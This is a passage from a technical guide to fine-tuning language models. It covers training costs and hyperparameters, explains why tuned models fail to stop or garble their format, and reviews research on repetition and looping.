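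A developer can avoid some of the waste by running the similarity filter before paying the teacher to write a response, since the filter needs only the instruction. Kim and colleagues instead loosened the filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.85, so that it rejected about 20% of instructions, and spread similar instructions across separate batches. This cut their data costs by 36%, and the tuned model's accuracy rose.

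Three failures in 16 runs is a guess for a team new to fine-tuning. Experienced teams have fewer. In O'Neill and colleagues' main set of 1,008 runs, 38 ended no better than the untuned model, and all 38 used LoRA at the highest learning rate tested. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) lost 11 of 1,070 runs in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, all because the GPU ran out of memory. The total cost excludes staff time, and one day of an engineer's pay would probably exceed it.

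### What real projects have spent

For Alpaca, in 2023, the data also cost more than the training. The data cost nearly $500, while training took three hours on eight A100s, the GPU generation before the H100, and cost under $100.

Fine-tuning a small model can take more compute than the worked example if it uses more data. In August 2026, the Hugging Face user jkminder published a 973-million-parameter chat model based on nanochat, an open-source project for training small models cheaply. Its SFT stage ran for 466 updates of about a million tokens each, or 488 million tokens in all. The formula gives 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take two hours on one H100 at 40% of peak speed and cost less than $10. Pretraining had used only 7.35 billion tokens, so SFT added nearly 7% to the total, compared with a millionth in the worked example.

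Long inputs raise the cost quickly. One of O'Neill and colleagues' datasets, from a customer's document-writing task, averages about 20,000 input tokens and 3,000 response tokens per example. One epoch of 5,000 such examples is 115 million tokens, which costs $55 at the hosted LoRA price.

A full post-training pipeline costs much more. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher took the base version of Llama 3.2 3B through midtraining, SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on a single machine in a few weeks. Renting eight H100s continuously for three weeks would cost $12,000 to $19,000 at the prices above.

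Research on training settings can also use a lot of computing. Before their main study, Harada and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings on each of six datasets. An average run on 1,000 examples took about 30 minutes, so the 576 runs would have taken nearly 300 hours if done one after another. Their results and those of similar studies let other developers start from sensible values and run fewer comparisons.

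### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate controls how far the optimiser moves the weights at each update. The model learns little before the run ends if the rate is too low, and the loss can rise if it is too high.

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab compared rates for 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33 across nine models and four business datasets. In their runs, the best LoRA rate was 0.001 for every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Using that rate everywhere, instead of choosing one for each run, raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats per token. A rise of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct tokens about 1% less probability on average.

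Recommendations still differ widely. Thinking Machines Lab's *SL hyperparams* page gives a formula that depends on the model's family and width. The chip maker AMD suggests ranges in its *Post-training workflows*, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) reports the settings used in a set of experiments. The table gives learning rates in units of 0.00001, with the formula's values calculated for the widths of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

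| Source | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 3 | 100 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2.9 to 4.7 | 29 to 47 |
| AMD | 0.5 to 1 | 10 to 50 |
| *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* | 1 | 10 |
| Harada and colleagues | 1 | 0.2 |

Other settings explain part of the spread. Thinking Machines Lab kept the learning rate constant throughout each run, whereas O'Neill and colleagues lowered it gradually towards the end. When they repeated some runs with a constant rate, results were worse in all six comparisons at 0.001 and better only at 0.0001. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* sets the LoRA scaling factor, alpha, to 64, while the two larger studies use 32. At the same learning rate, the higher alpha makes early changes to the model about twice as large. A developer who copies a learning rate should therefore copy the schedule and alpha with it.

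A learning rate that is too high does much more harm than one that is slightly too low. All of O'Neill and colleagues' failed runs used 0.003, only three times their recommended value, and the larger models were the most likely to fail. A cautious comparison could start at 0.0003 and try one value on either side.

The batch size is the number of examples the optimiser uses for each update. With 10,000 examples, a batch of 16 gives 625 updates per epoch and a batch of 64 gives 157. O'Neill and colleagues found that smaller batches reached a lower loss after one epoch, and that epoch time differed by only about 10% between batches of 8 and 64. Thinking Machines Lab also got its best results from small batches, and found that large ones hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

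Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, concluded the opposite, that small models benefit from larger batches combined with lower learning rates. The amount of data may explain the difference. They tuned on large collections of knowledge and skills data, where even a big batch allows many updates. With 5,000 examples, a batch of 1,000 would allow only five updates per epoch.

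### LoRA or full fine-tuning, and at what rank

Given a suitable learning rate, LoRA loses little on datasets of this size. In all 72 matched comparisons by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning's final validation loss was equal to or lower than LoRA's, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When a judge model graded the answers on the customers' tasks, LoRA did as well or better. Thinking Machines Lab found no difference in loss on small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA fell increasingly behind once a dataset held more information than the adapters could store.

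Harada and colleagues report that full fine-tuning did better on mathematics and LoRA slightly better on open-ended questions. That comparison is hard to rely on because the adapters probably changed the models very little. The LoRA learning rate was 500 times lower than the one O'Neill and colleagues recommend, and ten epochs on 1,000 examples in batches of 128 came to only about 80 updates.

A rough calculation suggests that rank-1 LoRA has enough capacity for a small dataset. Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which neural networks stored about two bits of information per parameter after long training, and estimates that a typical dataset contains about one bit per token. The 10,000 examples in the worked run have 5 million tokens, so memorising them would take about 5 million bits. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, which could store about 6 million bits.

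Rank affects loss as well as storage. O'Neill and colleagues found that rank 8 gave a loss 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher than rank 64. Rank 32 came within 0.003 nats of rank 64, and rank 128 gave almost no further improvement. They tested only two models on two datasets and did not adjust the learning rate for each rank, but the differences are so small that any rank from 16 to 64 is a reasonable choice.

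The choice of layers for the adapters matters more. Practitioners at first put adapters only on the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. The feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention adapters at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters at rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters.

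### Epochs and the number of examples

O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case, then rose. The judge's scores on the trained task still held steady or improved slightly up to eight epochs, but general instruction-following often declined.

For the same amount of training compute, new examples helped more than repeated ones. Training once on 10,000 examples gave a lower validation loss than training twice on 5,000, and similar substitutions helped in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. In the worked run, this suggests using 15,000 examples for two epochs instead of 10,000 for three. The training cost stays the same, and the cost of using the teacher model rises by about $41.

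These results apply most directly to models that can already follow instructions. O'Neill and colleagues call their starting models base models, but the untuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 on IFEval, and three of the larger models they tuned have "Instruct" in their names. A true base model also has to learn the chat template and when to stop, and may need a different number of passes over the data.

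Harada and colleagues started from twelve base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They trained three of them on both 1,000 and 20,000 examples and found no consistent advantage for the larger number, which fits LIMA's finding that 1,000 examples were enough to tune a model. By contrast, when O'Neill and colleagues tripled the examples from 5,000 to 15,000, validation loss fell by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another.

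Harada and colleagues used general benchmarks such as mathematics problems and exam questions, which mostly test abilities from pretraining, while O'Neill and colleagues measured how closely the model matched responses for one specialised task. So a small set of examples may be enough to make a model usable as an assistant, but a developer who wants precise behaviour in a narrow task has more reason to pay for extra examples.

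Validation loss can also reduce the cost of comparing settings. For a given model, dataset and tuning method, O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with lower loss usually got better grades from the judge. A developer can therefore rank the 12 runs by loss and pay a judge to grade only the best few. This pattern did not hold across epochs, where loss rose but grades did not fall, or between model families. Before any tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades.

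### Perplexity as a guide to the data

Harada and colleagues also looked for features of a dataset that predict how much it will improve benchmark scores. The best predictor was its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) under the untuned base model. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and at a probability of 0.1 the perplexity is 10. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains. Average example length predicted the gains less well, and similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.11.

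One explanation is that the model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would already write. If so, a developer choosing between two equally accurate teachers should prefer the one whose responses have lower perplexity under the student model. But the study compared only ten datasets. Three came from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks, many with very short answers, and FLAN made most benchmark results worse. The correlation may partly reflect the difference between FLAN and ordinary chat data. Low perplexity also isn't enough by itself, since the model would learn little from responses it already gives.

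The measurement takes little compute because it needs only the forward pass, which uses two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training. For the 5 million tokens in the worked example, it takes about three and a half minutes on an H100 at 40% of peak speed.

### Loss on the prompt

Most current recipes compute the loss only on the response. O'Neill and colleagues, jkminder and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* all do this. Including the prompt in the loss also trains the model to predict the user's messages.

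The effect of including input tokens in the loss depends on how long the input is relative to the response. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' datasets, an average example has about 5,500 input tokens and 167 response tokens. If every token counted equally, the input would supply 97% of the terms in the loss, and training would mostly fit the model to text that it will never have to write. With a 20-token question and a 400-token answer, including the input would make little difference. A compromise is to give input tokens a small weight in the loss mask instead of zero. At a weight of 0.01, the 5,500 input tokens would together count as much as 55 response tokens.

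Leaving the prompt out of the loss doesn't make the run noticeably cheaper, and hosted services still charge for the prompt tokens. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* (2025) defines the billed total as the tokens in the training dataset times the number of epochs, plus the validation tokens for each evaluation during the run. For long inputs like these, nearly all of the bill is for prompt tokens that are excluded from the loss.

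## Why a tuned model fails to stop or garbles its format

A fine-tuned model can reach a low training loss and still keep writing after it has answered a question correctly. Changing the learning rate rarely helps, because the cause is usually a mistake in preparing the data or running the model. Each answer in the training data needs an end token after it, the loss has to include that token, and the inference software has to stop generating when the model produces it.

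### How a model runs on

Suppose the end token has probability q at each point where an answer could naturally finish, such as the end of a sentence. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance that the model writes past k such points is

$$(1-q)^k$$

In the earlier example, the base model assigned the end token a probability of 0.05 after "Paris." If the probability is the same at every sentence ending, the model has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of continuing past 20 of them. With a probability of 0.9, the chance of continuing past three is 0.1%. Greedy decoding can be worse than random sampling because a token with a probability of 0.05 is rarely the most probable one, so the model may continue past all 20 endings and stop only at the length limit.

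The formula assumes that q stays constant, which is a simplification. Once a model has missed the obvious place to stop, it is writing text unlike its training examples, and q could rise or fall.

The extra text is often a new user message followed by another answer, because the model is continuing a transcript and the other speaker usually comes next. Xu and colleagues used the same tendency to get tuned models to write user messages for Magpie.

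Training can strengthen this tendency. By default, Hugging Face's tool counts every turn of a multi-turn conversation towards the loss, so the model is also trained to write the user's turns. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a developer printed a batch and found that the software had not excluded the questions from the loss. An AI model had recommended a setting that works only for prompt-completion pairs, but the developer's data was in conversation format, which needs a different setting.

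### No end token in the data

Some datasets have no end tokens. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, a bug report on Hugging Face's tool, vwxyzjn found that models never learned to stop because the tool had not added an end token after each conversation in a dataset stored as plain text. vwxyzjn printed the token IDs beside the attention mask, which has a 1 for real tokens and a 0 for padding, and the end token appeared only with a 0.

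The suggested fix was a template that writes an end token after the last message. This works for single questions, but in a longer conversation no end token would separate the earlier answers from the user's next message. A template should therefore write one after every assistant turn.

A 2025 version of Hugging Face's code adds an end token to plain text and plain prompt-completion pairs that lack one. For conversations, it relies on the chat template, so the end token will still be missing if the template doesn't close the assistant's turn. Decoding a few processed examples shows whether an end token follows each answer.

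### The end token masked as padding

An end token can be present in the data and still not count towards the loss. Many base models come without a padding token, and developers often use the end token for padding instead. Here is the end of the "Capital of France?" example with that choice, under three ways of building the loss mask:

| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
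| Token | assistant marker | Paris | . | end token | end token | end token |
| Purpose | prompt | answer | answer | ends the answer | padding | padding |
| Mask by token identity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask by position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Padding left unmasked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Software that masks by token identity sets the mask to 0 for every token with the padding ID. The real end token at position 9 has the same ID as the two fillers, so the software masks all three. Training then never rewards the model for stopping. In answers of several sentences, training also lowers the end token's probability, because the correct next token after every sentence except the last is another word.

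Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they advise against using the end token as padding, because a model trained that way would often keep generating text without stopping. They used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

The loss curve doesn't show the mistake. In the "Paris." example, masking by token identity removes the end token's large share of the loss, so the average loss per counted token falls from 1.204 to 0.308 and the run looks better than it is. A mask built by token identity caused the same problem in the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, where a developer reports that the loss fell steadily but the model always wrote to the length limit.

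Advice conflicts on whether the padding and end tokens should differ. An old version of the tool's manual, Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, warns users to keep them different. According to the current documentation, for version 1.12.0, the trainer uses the end token for padding if the model has no padding token. In a discussion of a code change by LeonEricsson (2025), a reviewer called this kind of fallback poor practice, but could not think of a better solution and preferred a line in the documentation to a warning.

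Both pieces of advice are right for the software they describe. The 2025 code from Hugging Face builds the mask by position. It copies each example's tokens as targets, then fills the padding positions with −100 so that the software ignores them. The real end token therefore keeps its target even though it has the same ID as the padding. The current documentation describes the padding mask the same way.

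The component that does this is called DataCollatorForLanguageModeling, but Hugging Face's general-purpose Transformers library has a component of the same name that masks every token whose ID matches the padding token's. A developer who imports the Transformers version, or copies an old script that does, reintroduces the error. The safest fix is a separate padding token, which works with both components.

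Some developers worry instead that unmasked padding will make a model stop too often. In *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?*, another forum thread, one contributor argues that the effect should be small in a model that generates text from left to right. The extra targets all come after an end token, so they mostly teach the model to follow one end token with another, and the software has already stopped generating by then. The same contributor mentions reports of models that generate little except end tokens, and offers code that includes only the first one in the loss, which has the same result as masking by position. Unmasked padding also distorts the logged loss, because hundreds of easy targets after a short answer bring the average close to zero.

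### Software that checks for a different token

A model can learn to end its turn correctly and still run on because the software is checking for a different token. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide to Hugging Face's generation function, explains that the software compares each new token's ID with a list in the model's generation settings. It doesn't use the end token in the tokeniser's settings, which is the one developers usually change.

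Many chat models have separate tokens for the end of a document and the end of a turn:

| Model | Ends a document | Ends a turn or message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 chat | 151643 | 151645 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 128001 | 128008, 128009 |

The released chat models stop on any token in their row. Their base versions learned the document token in pretraining. If a developer tunes a base Llama 3 on the official chat template but leaves the stopping list at 128001, the model generates 128009 after its answer, the software doesn't stop there, and the model writes the user's next turn. Qwen's base models already come with a chat template, but their other settings don't necessarily match it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face tells users to set the end token to the template's turn-closing marker.

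Most chat software hides special tokens, so a model whose turn-closing token is missing from the stop list looks the same as one that never learned to stop. Printing the raw output distinguishes them, because the first model emits the token in the right place. Forgather calls a stop list left with only the original end token's ID the most common bug after someone adds chat markers by hand. Listing both tokens fixes it in a minute, without retraining. If the list is empty, only the length limit or another stopping rule ends the text. A separate server may also override a correct list with its own.

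### Markers that LoRA leaves frozen

Each token has a row of numbers in the model's input layer and another in its output layer. The model computes a token's score by taking the dot product of its output row and the network's final internal state. When a developer adds new chat markers to a base model, the rows for those markers have not been pretrained.

Full fine-tuning updates the rows for new marker tokens along with the model's other weights. LoRA normally trains only the adapters in the attention and feed-forward layers, so the new rows keep their starting values. The adapters can still shift the internal state towards a marker's row, but this is an indirect way to learn one token. As a result, the model may leave out its turn-closing marker or put markers in the wrong places.

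Hugging Face's 2025 code guards against this when a user copies a chat template from another model. It makes the input rows of any newly added tokens trainable, along with the whole output layer, and warns that otherwise "the model may not learn to generate outputs with these new tokens". If the user supplies the template as a file, however, the user must add the tokens and enlarge the model's layers. The safeguard also covers only tokens that the code has just added, not markers that were already in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in pretraining.

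Training the output layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 8.4 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. The layer has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 525 million parameters, about twelve times as many as the rank-16 adapters. It uses less memory to close each turn with the end token that the base model learned in pretraining and to write the speaker labels in ordinary words. Huang and colleagues suspect that the choice of token matters little, as long as every answer ends with some special token.

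### Truncated examples

Training software truncates examples that exceed a maximum length. Hugging Face's tool keeps the first 1,024 tokens by default, so an example with a 900-token prompt and a 300-token answer would lose its last 176 tokens, including the end token. Shorter examples in the same dataset would keep their end tokens, so a model tuned on the mixture may stop properly after short answers but run on after long ones.

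When a prompt is long, truncation can remove the whole answer. O'Neill and colleagues' document-writing examples average about 20,000 input tokens, so the default length limit would leave most of them with no answer tokens to train on.

A model can learn to stop mid-sentence if the teacher model reached its own output limit while writing a response. The stored answer breaks off, and the training software then adds an end token to the unfinished sentence. Cutting a training example short doesn't have this effect, because there is no target after the last token. A developer can find the unfinished answers by searching for ones that don't end in punctuation, or by saving the stop reason that the teacher's software returns.

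The simplest fix is to raise the limit or drop the examples that exceed it. Huang and colleagues instead shortened the prompt and kept the whole answer. When a Reddit post made the prompt longer than 512 tokens, their code removed the post's last paragraph. In their sample, this cut the prompt from 519 tokens to 449, and what remained still ended with a complete sentence.

### Packed examples without boundaries

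Packing puts several short examples into one long sequence, which saves the computation that padding would waste. But the model may then condition on one example while learning to answer the next. If an answer about France follows an unrelated question about tax in the training data, the model may learn to drift between topics or to follow an answer with a new question.

The software prevents this by restarting the position numbers at the start of each example. A three-token example followed by a two-token one gets the positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, and the attention code treats each restart as a boundary. According to a warning in Hugging Face's 2025 code, only certain FlashAttention versions of the attention code reliably enforce these boundaries, and others may let examples contaminate one another. Developers without a supported version are safer turning packing off.

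The default packing method fits whole examples together and truncates any that are too long. The "wrapped" method fills every sequence completely and cuts examples wherever the limit falls, so an answer can begin in one sequence and end in another that doesn't contain the question.

### A different template in use

A tuned model has learned to answer after one exact sequence of tokens. If the software that runs it uses different markers, the answer may begin with a speaker's name, contain stray markers or ignore the request. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored zero when Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-R1's template.

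Invisible differences in spacing and tokenisation can matter too. Tokenisers usually join a space to the word after it, so a space at the end of the prompt can lead to odd output. Huang and colleagues end every prompt with "TL;DR:" and no space, and begin every summary with a space. The old Hugging Face manual gives a similar example from Llama 2. The label "### Assistant:" becomes four tokens by itself but five in the middle of a conversation, so code that searched for the four-token version could not find where answers began.

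The search in that example failed with an error message, but a mask that is off by one token can silently exclude the first word of every answer from the loss. Hugging Face's 2025 code tokenises the prompt alone and then with its answer, and warns if the second token sequence doesn't begin with the first. Using the wrong tokeniser does far more damage than misplacing a space. As the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out, the same token ID can stand for different text in two vocabularies, so even a well-trained model can produce nonsense.

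### Stopping too early

Raising the end token's probability helps a base model so much that Hewitt and colleagues included it in a short set of hand-written rules, but training can raise it too far. If half the sentence endings in a dataset also end the answer, a model that learned only this average would stop after each sentence with probability q = 0.5. Its chance of reaching a tenth sentence would be 0.5⁹, or 0.2%. A real model also takes the question into account, but it can learn which questions need long answers only if the data contains long answers. No reference summary in Huang and colleagues' training data exceeds 53 tokens, which is fine for summaries but would be a poor basis for an assistant that writes reports. The fix is to generate training answers whose length varies with the request.

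Padding can also cause early stopping, mainly in diffusion language models. These models start with a fixed number of blank positions and fill them in any order, usually beginning with those where the model is most confident. Since the model also has to fill the unused positions, training counts padding towards the loss. When the padding is made of end tokens, the model learns that late positions nearly always hold one.

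Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, found that before such a model has written anything, the probability it gives the end token at each position is close to the share of training answers that finish before that position. If 90% of the answers are under 500 tokens, that probability is about 0.9 at position 500. The model fills these late positions first, and the end tokens there make end tokens more probable at earlier positions, until almost no room is left for the answer. Giving the model more space therefore makes its answers shorter.

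Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, tested a repair. They put one end token after each answer and filled the remaining positions with seven different padding tokens in a repeating cycle, so that no single filler became highly probable. They fine-tuned the base version of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on 500,000 examples with each kind of padding, using LoRA for three epochs. With 1,024 positions to fill, the results were:

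| Benchmark | Accuracy, end-token padding | Accuracy, Rainbow Padding | Mean answer length in tokens, end-token padding | Mean answer length in tokens, Rainbow Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.9% | 34.3% | 1.4 | 285.7 |
| GSM8K | 40.2% | 79.6% | 10.6 | 115.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 20.7% | 40.2% | 13.7 | 129.3 |

Kim and colleagues used random subsets of somewhat more than 100 problems from each of the two mathematics benchmarks, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are far larger. The method also repaired a model that already had the fault. One epoch of LoRA training (about six GPU-hours in total on two H200s) raised the official instruction-tuned LLaDA from 3.0% to 72.7% on GSM8K.

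The number of different padding tokens mattered here. GSM8K accuracy was 15.9% with one, 58.3% with three, 79.6% with seven and 76.5% with twenty. But Liu and colleagues later got better results with a single padding token. They blocked the model from generating it and stopped at the first end token once every position before it was filled. Averaged over four benchmarks and three decoding settings, their method beat Rainbow Padding by 3.6 points on LLaDA and 7.0 on another diffusion model, Dream. So using several padding tokens isn't essential if the software keeps padding out of the answer.

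Banning the end token is a poor substitute. It raised LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy from 28% to 71% when only the first answer was scored, but the model often went on to repeat its reasoning and answer.

Ordinary language models don't have this problem. They predict each token only from the tokens before it, so padding at the end of a training example doesn't affect the answer before it.

### Checking one batch and one generation

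A developer can find most of these errors in a few minutes, before paying for a full run. Raschka recommends printing one batch with its token IDs, targets, decoded text and the loss for each token. This should be the batch the model receives, after templating, truncation, packing and masking.

1. Find the end of every assistant turn. The end token should be there, and its mask value should be 1.
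2. Check that the user's messages and the padding have a mask value of 0, and that the first word of each answer has a 1.
3. Look for answers that break off. With packing, check that the position numbers restart at each example.
4. Format one training question with the software that will run the model. The token IDs should match the training example exactly, up to and including the assistant marker.
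5. After a short trial run, generate an answer to that question with greedy decoding, special tokens visible and a generous length limit.

If the output contains the right end token and then continues, the list of stop tokens is wrong. If the end token never appears, the developer should recheck the first step and then check whether LoRA has left that token frozen. Nonsense from the first word suggests the wrong tokeniser or template. If greedy decoding gives a clean answer but sampling does not, the temperature is probably too high.

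## Repetition and looping

A model that has learned when to stop can still get stuck partway through an answer, repeating the same sentence until the software cuts it off at the length limit. A missing end token can produce similar output, but correcting the loss mask doesn't fix a true loop, because the answer never reaches a point where stopping would be natural.

### What counts as a loop

Verbatim loops are the easiest kind of repetition to measure. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some 30-token sequence occurs in it at least 20 times. A looser threshold of 10 tokens and 10 occurrences raised the rate for one strong model from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra responses they inspected were harmless, such as a derivation that kept reusing one algebraic expression. A repeated 30-token sentence meets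 the stricter definition only after filling 600 tokens, so the test needs a generous length limit. For instruction-tuned models, which write shorter answers, they lowered the required number of occurrences to 10.

A response can also repeat one idea in different words. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, a model explained repeatedly, with small variations, that the letters of a two-letter word are in alphabetical order. Counting exact matches can miss this kind of repetition, so a person or a judge model has to read the responses.

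Repeating a stock phrase across answers is a loss of variety rather than a loop, because each answer may contain the phrase only once. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tuned a model on synthetic financial data and found invented figures such as "USD 3.3 billion" recurring in summaries of unrelated documents.

### Repetition in the training text

Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to looping in 2020 by showing that language models produce dull, repetitive text under greedy decoding and similar methods. They proposed top-p sampling, which draws the next token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. This reduced the problem but did not explain why a repetitive continuation would be the most probable one.

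In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked to the training text for the cause of repetitive output. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. "The cat sat the cat sat" contains five such sequences, three of them distinct, so its rep-2 is 40%. They sorted the text in each of five datasets by rep-2, split it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training data.

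They also tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca's examples, on instruction data built from Wikipedia articles, and on a mixture:

| Fine-tuning data | Rep-2 of the data | Rep-2 of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The datasets also differ in subject, style and format, so this comparison doesn't isolate repetition. A second experiment isolates it better. While training GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, which lowered the output's rep-2 from 47% to 10%. Hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 38%. The method also raised perplexity on real text from 22 to 28, because ordinary writing repeats names and topic words, and a model predicts these better when it can attend to their earlier uses.

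### Self-reinforcement and copying circuits

Once a sentence has appeared twice in a language model's context, the model becomes more likely to produce it a third time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions before levelling off, and this happened even with strings of random words.

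Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned, as a shortcut, to copy whatever followed an earlier passage when the recent words match it. The model can't have learned to repeat sentences simply by imitating loops, since only 0.02% of the sentences in its Wikipedia training corpus repeat the one before. A sentence's probability rises fastest with repetition if it was high at the start, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences.

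Attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a text, can carry out this copying. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off such heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Switching off three or more of the strongest cut the model's recall on letter patterns such as "XHXH" by about 75%. That test measures pattern recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about loops, but it does show why removing the heads is a poor remedy, because a model also needs them to learn from examples in its prompt. Doan and colleagues report a better trade-off from switching off certain neurons in the middle layers, which reduced repetition with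 a small loss of recall.

### Repetition as a fallback

A model may also repeat itself because it has nothing new to add. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) prompted models to list more facts than exist, for example 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Small models mostly repeated items, while larger ones invented new ones. Within a single answer, a model typically gave correct items first, then invented some, then repeated itself. Instruction-tuned models repeated less and invented more than their base versions.

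Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give evidence that repetition has more than one mechanism. They cut 16,000 ordinary sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia, a family of open research models, continue them with greedy decoding. The output became a repeating cycle in 82% of cases. For each cycle, they then built a second prompt that showed it twice, so the model only had to copy it.

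The model's output was identical after ordinary prompts and in the copying condition, but its internal behaviour differed. After an ordinary prompt, it gave the cycle's tokens high probability from the first repetition, whereas in the copying condition the probability started low and climbed. Some attention heads contributed in both conditions, others in only one. After ordinary prompts, the shared heads reached full strength only once the text contained two copies of the cycle, so perhaps something other than copying starts the loop and copying then keeps it going.

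The fallback behaviour could be that first step, but Mahaut and Franzon did not test this, and high probability from the outset doesn't look like uncertainty. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks the knowledge to continue may still give high probabilities once it has switched to a fallback, which could reconcile the fallback explanation with the high probabilities.

It is also undecided how much repetition depends on the training text and how much on the network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026) compared 17 pretrained models. In each run, a model started from two random tokens and repeatedly produced the most probable next token, with only the latest two tokens as input. One token ended up repeating forever in 43% of runs with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 5% of runs with GPT-Neo, a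 model of similar size and design trained on the same corpus.

The same text can therefore produce different tendencies. Removing near-duplicate documents from the corpus barely changed the result for a larger Pythia model (43% instead of 46%), although that model also made about one and a half passes over its smaller corpus. These results don't refute the training experiments by Li and colleagues, and they may not apply to answers. Vera Zúñiga notes that as few as nine tokens of preceding text can change a model's behaviour on this task.

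### Loops from imperfect learning

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The test used 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, with 20 responses per problem at each temperature and a limit of 30,000 tokens. All nine models looped under greedy decoding:

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
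| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher, so the gap between 4% and 30% must come largely from errors in learning. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception, because they often solved a problem and then got stuck repeatedly announcing that they would now present the answer.

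In one case, Pipis and colleagues cut a student's response just before its final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. At a temperature of 0.7, a judge model found a useful new insight in 1 of the student's 50 continuations and 34 of the teacher's 50. In another response, which had already been repeating itself for some time, the teacher got stuck as well, so a repetitive context can evidently trap a stronger model too.

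Their Proposition 3.1 explains how a student can loop where its teacher would not. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p. With probability p it does something easy that is the same in every situation, such as restating the problem. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. The loss is lowest when those probabilities match the average frequencies in the data:

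$$q_{\text{easy}} = p, \qquad q_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

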